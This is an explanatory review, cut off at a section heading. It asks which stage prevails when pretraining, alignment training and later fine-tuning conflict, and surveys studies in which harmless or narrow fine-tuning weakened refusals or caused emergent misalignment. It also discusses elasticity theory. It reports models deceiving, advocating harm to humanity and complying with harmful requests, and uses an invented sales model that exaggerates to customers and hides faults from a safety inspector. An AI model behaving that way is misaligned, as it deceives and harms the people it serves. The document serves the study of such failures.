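# Which signal prevails when pretraining, alignment training and later fine-tuning disagree

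## The stages of training and what it means for one to prevail

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers train it in stages, first on a very large body of general text, then on a smaller body of selected text, and finally on examples and scores that turn it into an assistant. Firms and individuals who obtain the finished model often train it again for their own purposes. Every stage changes the same set of numbers, the model's parameters, and different stages may push them in different directions.

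A model might be pretrained on text that includes many novels, news reports and essays in which AI systems deceive the people who run them. Its developer then trains it to answer honestly. Later, a firm that sells electric bicycles fine-tunes it on selected sales conversations in which the seller exaggerated the battery's range and closed the sale. When a customer asks how far the bicycle goes on one charge, the three stages of training push the model toward conflicting answers.

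### What a training step changes

The loss is the number that training tries to lower. For a text of $T$ tokens, the usual loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. Low loss on a text therefore means the model gives that text a high probability.

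After each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly reduce the loss on those examples. It then moves the parameters a short way in that direction, scaling the step by a factor called the learning rate.

Researchers often measure how much a stage has changed a model's answers overall with the KL divergence, which indicates how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is $\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$, which is zero when the two are identical. If the bicycle model gave 90% to an accurate range and 10% to an inflated one before the sales training, and 50% to each afterwards, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.51.

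The training loss on sales conversations contains no term for honesty. If the parameters that support honest answers also affect sales talk, the new gradients will change them regardless of the effect on honesty. When a network loses behavior it learned earlier because it is trained on new data, the effect is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen.

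### The stages in order

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of stages, each with its own data and its own objective (the quantity that the stage raises or lowers). Each stage starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Most companies do not publish these details, but two open projects do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see how text about AI affects their later behavior. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented the data and settings used at every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

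Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of vast amounts of text. Tice and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of web text. Stories of deceptive AIs enter the training data at this stage, where they would be a small part of the text. For some of their models, Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI behavior amounting to about 1% of the corpus. That is still about 5 billion tokens, more than their models saw in the entire stage two after pretraining.

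Midtraining continues next-token training on selected documents. The term has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, but the stage is usually shorter than pretraining and longer than the stages that follow. Tice and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for it, half from long documents, most of the rest from higher-quality web text, and 1 billion from multiple-choice questions. A developer can also use this stage to describe the character the assistant should have.

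Everything after that is post-training. It includes alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The loss is the same as before, but it can be limited to the assistant's tokens, as it is in the SFT settings that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists for OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the same institute. Tice and colleagues made two passes over 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, for about 4 billion tokens. In the bicycle model's SFT, the developer supplies example answers that admit a product's faults.

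Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. A pair for the bicycle model might contain a plain statement of the battery's range and a flattering one. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It measures how much each answer's probability has risen relative to a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, then trains the model to make that rise larger for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues describe DPO as carrying an implicit KL penalty, because using the frozen copy as the baseline discourages the model from moving far from it. Tice and colleagues used 270,000 pairs, 26,000 of them about safety.

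In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers count the data for this stage in prompts or steps because the model produces the text. One Olmo 3 variant learned mathematics by RL from 13,300 problems. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for 450 steps. Tice and colleagues left RL out, which limits how far their results apply to commercial models, where RL is now routine.

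| Stage | Tice and colleagues, 6.9B model | Olmo 3, 7B Instruct model | Peak learning rate, Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 billion tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens | 0.0003 |
| Midtraining | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens, then 50 billion with long documents | 0.0002 |
| SFT | 2.15 million conversations | 2.15 million prompts | 0.00008 |
| Preference optimization | 270,000 pairs | 260,000 pairs | 0.000001 |
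| RL | none | 450 steps in *WildTrace* | 0.000001 in *WildTrace* |

Later fine-tuning is further training of an already aligned model, by its developer or by someone else, and it has no typical size. Feng and colleagues used 200 million tokens in their experiments on small models. Far less data can change how a model behaves. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 1,000 examples can turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions well. The bicycle firm would probably need no more sales conversations than that.

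### Four tests of prevailing

The most direct test of which stage prevails is how the model behaves on prompts like those used in the last stage. For the bicycle model, this means asking it customers' questions and counting the exaggerations in its answers. This test favors the last stage, because its data covered this kind of prompt.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in an invented world where a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for dispatchers, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example choices. When following the charter and simply seeking profit led to the same choice in every example, the model followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of the examples (2%) showed profit being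 put ahead of the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

In situations that no stage covered, a model's behavior depends on what it generalized from each stage. Suppose the bicycle model, now working inside the firm, has to summarize battery faults for a safety inspector, a task unlike any of its sales conversations or honesty examples. Tice and colleagues tested this kind of generalization by withholding 1,503 of their 4,174 test questions when they generated the synthetic documents. Baines and colleagues tried a milder version, in which two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the midtraining documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The model followed those clauses 53% of the time, against 19% for a control model that had not been trained on the charter. The documents evidently had some effect beyond that of the examples, but a weak one given how extensively they covered the rules.

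One can also measure the probability that the model still gives to earlier data, instead of judging what it writes. After later fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues computed the loss on the new data, the post-training data and the pretraining data. For the bicycle model, these would be its losses on sales talk, the honest example answers and the stories of deceptive machines. Feng and colleagues found that models with nearly the same loss on the post-training data before later fine-tuning could differ clearly afterwards, so a low loss at the end of post-training did not predict how much of its effect would remain.

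The last test is how fast an earlier behavior returns when someone trains for it again. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models towards a behavior, such as safe answers or positive sentiment, and then in the opposite direction. They then repeated the first round of training from the checkpoints whose scores had returned closest to the level before any of this training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the behavior returned. So the first round had left something in the parameters that the score didn't detect, and Huang and colleagues advise against auditing alignment by behavior alone.

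These tests can give different results for a single model. The version of GLM-4.5-Air that chose profit after training that included 2% conflicting examples could still recall the charter's clauses, and its answers in ordinary chat stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as those of the version that followed the charter. Midtraining therefore appears to have prevailed if the model is judged only by its answers, but not if it is judged only by how it dispatches ships.

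The bicycle model could give mixed results across all four criteria. It might exaggerate to customers, report faults accurately to the inspector, give the old stories of scheming machines nearly as high a probability as before, and return to plain answers after a few honest examples. A model may also follow each signal in a different context, making inflated claims in sales chats, answering honestly elsewhere, and writing about deceptive machines when a user asks for fiction.

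### Why a before-and-after comparison settles little

Suppose the tests agree and the bicycle model exaggerates everywhere. The sales training may have prevailed because it came last, but it also differed from the honesty training in its amount of data, its objective, and the size of its parameter updates. Any of these differences could have decided the outcome. If the model had stayed honest, the firm may simply have set the learning rate too low to change its behavior.

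Real pipelines change all four at once. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, pretraining came first and made about 1.4 million updates, each on about 4 million tokens, to reduce the loss on every token. Preference optimization came near the end and made about 2,000 updates by comparing pairs of answers, at a peak learning rate 300 times lower than in pretraining. Smaller settings also change. The OLMo 2 configuration in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* uses weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, during midtraining but not during SFT.

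Experimenters therefore hold some of these things fixed. Baines and colleagues gave their control model the same number of midtraining tokens on unrelated subjects, so that the charter's content was the only planned difference. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does the same, matching its documents on animal welfare with 13.6 million tokens of ordinary web text. This matching shows that the content mattered, but not whether it would have mattered more if it had come later.

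Feng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of order. They fixed the total amount of post-training data at one pass and moved a share of it into pretraining. Keeping all of it for post-training gave the lowest loss immediately afterwards, while moving some of it earlier gave better retention after later fine-tuning. However, the model saw the moved data mixed with ordinary web text and at the pretraining learning rate, so timing was not the only thing that changed.

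The cost of training also limits the evidence. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, which are high-end AI chips, to train each of their main models, and they could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Feng and colleagues could vary many settings because most of their models had only 135 million parameters. There is little evidence from well-controlled experiments on models close to the size of commercial ones.

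### The competing views

One view is that the latest training prevails because each stage overwrites any earlier behavior that conflicts with it. The elasticity view is that an aligned model tends to return to its pretraining distribution when it is trained further, because pretraining supplied so much more of the data. A related view is that pretraining leaves a lasting alignment prior, which is the spread of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when asked to act as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues report that differences in this prior persisted through identical SFT and DPO. The shallow-alignment view is that alignment training changes the model's token probabilities mainly at the start of an answer, so older behavior can resurface after the opening words.

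## The view that the latest training prevails

On this view, the data a model was trained on last shape its current behavior, even when the data are unrelated to that behavior, because the new loss usually includes nothing to preserve earlier behavior.

The strongest form of this view makes testable predictions. A small amount of new data should weaken earlier behavior, even if the data are harmless and unrelated to that behavior. Further passes over the same data should weaken it more. Differences in pretraining should have little effect on how the final model behaves.

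### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models as an ordinary customer might. Both models, Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, already had extensive safety training. The fine-tuning data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used public collections of instructions with helpful answers. They trained each model for one epoch, or one pass over a collection, and used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2.

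Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. Each comparison used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), so the prompt could not explain the difference.

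After one epoch on Alpaca, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly produced somewhat smaller increases. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data raises the rate more with far fewer examples, but the Alpaca result supports this view more strongly because nobody compiled that dataset to weaken refusals.

Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which case almost any new data might do the same. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. In datasets like Alpaca, the assistant mostly does what the user asks, and a model could learn from these harmless examples to comply in general rather than refuse. If the bicycle firm fine-tuned its model only on accurate and helpful sales conversations, the model might become readier to tell a customer how to break someone else's lock.

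Refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals, in both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suspect that the safety data or the pretraining text covered some categories better than others. If so, the earlier stages still influenced which refusals weakened most.

The prediction about further passes did worst. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% after one epoch on Alpaca, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. If each pass simply overwrote more of the safety training, the rate should have kept rising or leveled off. Qi and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, in which the model fits the training examples so closely that it answers other requests less well, including harmful ones. The rate counts only answers given the top grade for harmfulness, so a harmful but clumsy answer lowers it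 just as a refusal does. The fall is therefore weak evidence that any safety returned.

### Harmless fine-tuning of newer models

Both of those models are now old. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six small models from the Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,000 harmless examples, which a Gemini model had written using Dolly as a pattern, and on translations of those examples into eight other languages. Varying the language, random seed and settings gave them 357 models to compare, including the six originals. They scored each model by the share of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench that it complied with.

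| Experiment | Model | Harmless data | Before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B | English examples | 30.2% | 65.5% |
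| Hawkins and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | English examples | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | English examples | 83.2% | 69.8% |

Only the direction of change can be compared between the two experiments in the table, because one counts only the most harmful answers and the other counts any compliance. The newer models did not all change in the same direction. Gemma-3-1B complied more than twice as often after training, while Qwen3-0.6B complied less. Qwen3-0.6B also complied less with harmless requests, so the fall may reflect general damage. As with GPT-3.5 Turbo, more epochs did not make things worse. Hawkins and colleagues found the sharpest changes after one epoch, not three.

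The models with 3 to 4 billion parameters changed less, but tests in English could miss some changes. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in English hardly changed its behavior on English requests, while fine-tuning it in Portuguese quadrupled the number of harmful Portuguese requests it complied with. The examples had roughly the same meaning in each language, so neither their subject nor their place in the training sequence explains the difference.

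Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the internal representations that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In five of the six models, fine-tuning in English moved these representations furthest, yet the English versions often had the compliance rates closest to the original model's. The last stage can therefore change a great deal inside a model without changing whether it refuses.

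How safe a model is before fine-tuning also affects how much safety it loses. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven ordinary tasks. Mistral-7B, which complied with 65.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before fine-tuning, became substantially less safe even with cautious settings. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B started at 12.75% and 9.5% and lost less safety under those settings, though all three models lost much more at a higher learning rate.

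Single percentages in this literature deserve some caution. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety scores varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Hawkins and colleagues averaged over three random seeds partly for this reason, but many reported results come from one run. It is well established that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but it is hard to predict by how much in a particular model.

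### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments so far, the last stage weakened a behavior that its data did not mention. It can also create a new behavior far outside the subject of its data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that advocated eradicating humanity. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

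This is probably the best evidence that late training strongly affects behavior. OpenAI's alignment training had covered a wide range of conversation and the new data covered one kind of task, yet the model's behavior changed on subjects that only the earlier training had covered. In the bicycle example, training the model to exaggerate a battery's range might also lead it to hide faults from the safety inspector.

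The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the experimenters picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models from four families. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences and scored how each model completed them. When a sentence began with a friend's betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship after training on secure code and described armed revenge after training on insecure code. Comparing the secure-code and insecure-code versions of each model separates the effect of the insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

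GPT-4o showed the effect again, most strongly on deception, where misaligned answers rose by 23.1 percentage points. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both random seeds, and three others showed it with one. All 12 were last trained on the same insecure code, so recency alone cannot explain why most of them did not show the effect.

The effect also depended on how long the last stage lasted. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its roughly 40 training steps. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill before their other answers became measurably worse. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level by step 8 in one run, and its alignment score fell sharply afterwards. A shorter last stage would have taught it to write insecure code with little or no broader misalignment.

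Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, produced misalignment in all 12 models. The misalignment appeared early in training, and stopping soon enough to avoid it meant losing much of the task performance. But reckless advice about patients is close to the benchmark's questions about harm and safety, so much of this result may be the trained behavior itself. Truthfulness, which is further from the training data, declined in seven of the 12 models.

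Models that resist insecure code can still give misaligned answers at high rates after fine-tuning on other data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of misaligned answers of 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% on financial data and 27.3% on sports data, measured on 168 prompts outside those subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), makes the broadest comparison, with eight open models, 13 sets of bad examples and 3,202 test items.

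Domingues and colleagues tested eight behaviors, among them deception, discrimination and flattering agreement with the user. They excluded items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. Since some models misbehave often before any fine-tuning, they expressed each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse. If $r$ is the rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

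$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every scored answer became misaligned. The average shift over all behaviors and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B. The two newest models barely shifted, with averages of 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

It is too early to conclude that newer models resist late training. Gemma-4-31B still had a shift of 0.425 for deception, enough to raise a deception rate of 60% to 77%. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method adjusted its attention components in only 16 of 64 layers, which may have limited how much the training could change the model. At the other end of the ranking, Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect worse answers in general. Each result also comes from a single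 training run.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a matching model on the same prompts with good answers, and those models hardly shifted. The latest training therefore caused broad misbehavior only when its answers were bad.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible and saw a consistent effect of insecure code only above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and susceptibility, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not test that threshold. Insecure code also produced no misaligned answers on average when they asked their eight models the eight original questions. Most of the misalignment in their comparison came from other datasets.

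*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments that produced emergent misalignment, but the outcome was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Some of the measured change may come from such surface features and the choice of test rather than from a stable change in the model.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation of why narrow data have broad effects. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Several features corresponded to misaligned characters, and one for a toxic persona controlled the misbehavior most strongly. On this account, the bad examples strengthen a character that the model can already represent, and that character then affects its answers on every subject.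 They also found the effect in models without safety training, so lost alignment training cannot fully explain it. Domingues and colleagues point out that the cause remains in dispute. Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent that the examples imply or to properties of the training process.

Later training can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues restored alignment by training on a few hundred harmless examples. This further supports the view that the latest training prevails, although *An Emergent Mirage* reports an almost immediate recovery that depended mostly on the length of the training answers. Whether the misalignment can return after such a repair is a separate question.

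### How much pretraining still shows

If the latest training decided everything, models with different pretraining should end up alike after fine-tuning on the same bad examples. Some evidence suggests they do, at least roughly. Tice and colleagues pretrained models on different amounts and kinds of text about AI, then fine-tuned them on a narrow set of harmful examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that all four pretraining conditions showed emergent misalignment, including the one that was least misaligned beforehand.

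The late data causes the misalignment, but earlier training stages help determine which questions it appears on. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of pretrained and instruction-trained models as they read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. From these recordings, the researchers could predict how aligned the answers to individual questions would be after the fine-tuning.

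Outside researchers cannot run a cleaner test on commercial models because only the developer can change their pretraining. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) therefore built an artificial language and controlled every stage of training. Each text in the language is a sequence of abstract steps. A domain determines which steps can occur and which can follow which, much as a topic does in ordinary language. A task determines which steps the model must return as its answer.

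Every task has two coherent answers, such as the last step in a sequence or the first. Askin and colleagues labelled one answer aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is harmful in itself. They pretrained a model the size of GPT-2 small on all the domains and tasks, then aligned it by SFT on the aligned answers in all of them. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the misaligned answer to one task in one domain and measured how much more often it gave misaligned answers in the other domains.

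They then varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task this made little difference: misalignment in the other domains rose by 15% to 18% at every share. On the hardest task, the rise in the other domains roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%. This was partly because the fine-tuned domain itself became more misaligned, but the rise also grew as a share of the misalignment in that domain, from 20% to 37%.

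The result for the easiest task fits the strong form of the view surprisingly well. Even when all of the pretraining answers were misaligned, so that the model encountered the aligned variant only in alignment training, the later misalignment spread no further than usual. The result for the hardest task contradicts it, since misalignment from the same late data spread twice as far after a different pretraining. Askin and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposure matters most for tasks the model has not learned well. It is uncertain how far this applies to real harm, because the model is very small and the two variants differ only by convention.

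Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers written in ordinary language, in one of three subjects and one of four tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing. The misalignment carried over to new subjects more readily than to new tasks. A model that learned to give bad tutoring in medicine also tended to tutor badly in finance, but it was less likely to write harmful summaries. The latest training therefore affects similar tasks most, even when the subject changes.

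### Why ordinary post-training forgets less

If each stage freely overwrote the ones before it, post-training should destroy much of what a model learned in pretraining. Studies of continual learning, or training on one task after another, often report such losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten of these studies in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* and classed the forgetting in seven as high. They then measured forgetting in widely used models by comparing nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training.

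An average score can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some facts while it gains others. Harmon and colleagues therefore counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before a stage and wrongly after it. On multiple-choice tests some of these changes are lucky guesses that later fail. With $k$ options and average accuracies $a_{pre}$ and $a_{post}$, the share to expect from guessing is

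$$F_{chance} = \frac{1 - a_{pre}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{post})$$

On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is 2 percentage points. If 14% of the questions had changed from right to wrong, the corrected figure for forgetting would be 12%, which is within the 10% to 20% range that Harmon and colleagues call moderate.

By this measure, turning a pretrained model into an assistant caused low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason step by step caused similar forgetting but large gains in mathematics and logic. Further reasoning training on small datasets caused little forgetting or improvement. Larger models usually forgot less. Training in stages therefore does not generally cause catastrophic forgetting, and the strong form of the view does not hold for knowledge.

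The exceptions suggest that these pipelines may differ from the cases of erosion in the breadth of their training data. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mix of reasoning data, had low to moderate forgetting, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on a narrower set about programming, had consistently high forgetting. Insecure code and bad medical advice are also narrow. Breadth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Alpaca and Dolly are fairly broad and still weakened refusals.

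The later data may also have to contain the behavior in question. Developers usually include it in their own pipelines, as Tice and colleagues did in their SFT, but customers' fine-tuning data often contain no refusals. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%. Both rates were well above the model's original 5.5%.

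The choice of safety examples can matter more than their number. In the *DataRx* experiments, Zhang and colleagues added safety examples amounting to 1% of the data while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on seven tasks. When they chose the examples at random, attacks on the finished model succeeded 59.23% of the time on average. When they chose examples for which the model's own answer fell furthest short of the safe one, the average dropped to 13.70%. Nearly all of the fine-tuning data was the same in both cases, so the content of a small part of it affected the outcome more than the fact that it came last.

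The experiments also measure different things. Harmon and colleagues mainly tested knowledge and reasoning, whereas Qi and colleagues tested whether a model refuses. In some of the forgetting that Harmon and colleagues did find, the models still had the knowledge, but the latest training had changed how they answered. Models that had trained heavily on code would put a correct answer inside a program, or reply with a number when the question asked for a letter.

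Refusing is also a way of responding, and a model can stop refusing without losing any facts. The latest training may therefore override ways of responding quite easily and knowledge much less easily. But knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, which uses far more data than the post-training that produces most refusals. Knowledge could resist later training as much because of this larger amount of data as because it differs in kind from a way of responding.

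## The view that pretraining pulls the model back

Pretraining uses much more data than alignment training, which might explain why knowledge survives later training but refusals do not. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025, builds a theory on this idea. It defines elasticity as an aligned model's return toward its pretraining distribution, the probabilities it gave to texts before alignment training.

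Elasticity and the view that the latest training prevails both predict that harmless fine-tuning will weaken refusals, but they predict different behavior in their place. The bicycle model would become more like the salespeople in its new data if the latest training prevails, but more like the pretrained model if it is elastic, whatever the sales conversations contain.

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and rebound, an aligned model's fast return toward that distribution once training in the opposite direction begins. They claim that a model rebounds faster the more thoroughly a developer has aligned it. They formally define a model as elastic if a simple procedure can bring it back to within a fixed distance of the pretrained model using far less data than the alignment training did.

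### Training as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Compression gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, and the ideal code for a token of probability $p$ has $-\log_2 p$ bits. The average code length per token is the training loss measured in bits, so a model with a lower loss on a dataset compresses it better.

Ji and colleagues write every text as a string of 0s and 1s, which traces a path down a branching tree. The weight of a branch is the share of texts that take it. They assume that a model can learn these weights exactly down to some depth, which grows with the size of the model. When a model learns several datasets, the weight of each branch is an average in which every dataset counts in proportion to its size $|D_i|$:

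$$p = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\, p_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Suppose 20% of pretraining texts and 80% of alignment texts take a certain branch, and there are 10,000 times as many pretraining texts as alignment texts. The combined weight of that branch is 20.006%.

The compression rate of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length. Datasets with more varied texts are harder to compress for that reason alone, so Ji and colleagues subtract $\log M$ from this rate, where $M$ is the number of endpoints in the dataset's tree at the depth the model can learn. The result is the normalized compression rate, and a lower rate means better compression.

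### The theorem and the springs

The theorem concerns a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, a smaller alignment dataset $D_2$, and a still smaller dataset $D_3$ from later fine-tuning. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$, which is very large, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, which is very small. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the normalized compression rates of the pretraining and alignment data, then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} < 0, \qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} > 0$$

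The symbol $\Theta$ means "of the same order as", so the equation fixes the ratio only up to a constant factor. As the new dataset grows, the model compresses the pretraining data slightly better and the alignment data worse, and the second change is about $k$ times as large.

A model with 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1 billion tokens of alignment training has a $k$ of 10,000. If a little fine-tuning lowered the rate on the pretraining data by 0.00001, the rate on the alignment data would rise by about 0.1. The ratio varies widely between models. It would be about 125 for Tice and colleagues' models if SFT counts as the alignment training.

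Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair applies the same force to both springs, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness and the change in compression rate to the stretch, so the stiff pretraining spring hardly moves and the soft alignment spring stretches much more. The analogy fits the sizes of the changes better than their directions, because both springs lengthen when pulled, but in the theorem one compression rate falls and the other rises.

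### Problems with the theorem

The theorem describes a model that learns all three datasets together, so the calculation depends on their sizes but not on the order of training. In the branch example, such a model would follow the branch 20.006% of the time, which means alignment training would have changed almost nothing to begin with. Real alignment training changes a model's answers a great deal, probably in large part because it comes last.

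A defender could reply that text formatted as a conversation with an assistant is rare in pretraining, so a model learns most of what it knows about such prompts from alignment data. But then the two datasets hardly compete on those prompts, and the ratio of their total sizes is a poor predictor of which will prevail there.

There is also some direct evidence that the pretraining schedule matters, an effect that a formula containing only dataset sizes cannot capture. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models pretrained on different schedules and then fine-tuned only on aligned examples. After fine-tuning, the models' free answers were about equally well aligned, but the next-token probabilities still differed. Models from a balanced schedule gave more probability to misaligned completions than models from an imbalanced one.

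The directions of change in the theorem are doubtful too. In an earlier version of the proof, both rates rise. A small hand calculation agrees with neither version. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the pretraining data favor one of them by 75% to 25%. The alignment data and the new data also favor one token by that margin, but each is as likely to disagree with pretraining as to agree. With $k = 100$, adding a little new data slightly worsens the average compression of the pretraining data and improves that of the alignment data by 100 times as much.

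The theorem's ratio is therefore right, but its signs are reversed. Pretraining dominates the mixture so heavily that the model is overconfident about the alignment data, and unrelated data slightly reduce that overconfidence. The proof wrongly drops a term of order $1/k^2$ while calculating a quantity that is itself of order $1/k^2$. The theorem is still right that a small addition changes the fit to a small dataset far more than the fit to a large one. Whether the fit gets worse depends on how the new data relate to the alignment data. The theorem assumes they are unrelated, so it does not cover data written to oppose the alignment data, such as unsafe answers.

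The theorem also does not imply that well-aligned models return faster to their pretrained state. A larger alignment dataset makes $k$ smaller, so alignment should erode less. The claim requires a different explanation, in which the model behaves like a spring that pulls back harder the further it is stretched. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends elasticity to single training examples, explains rebound in this way. On this account, dataset size matters only through its effect on the model's distance from the pretrained state. The case for elasticity therefore rests mostly on experiments.

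### The resistance experiment

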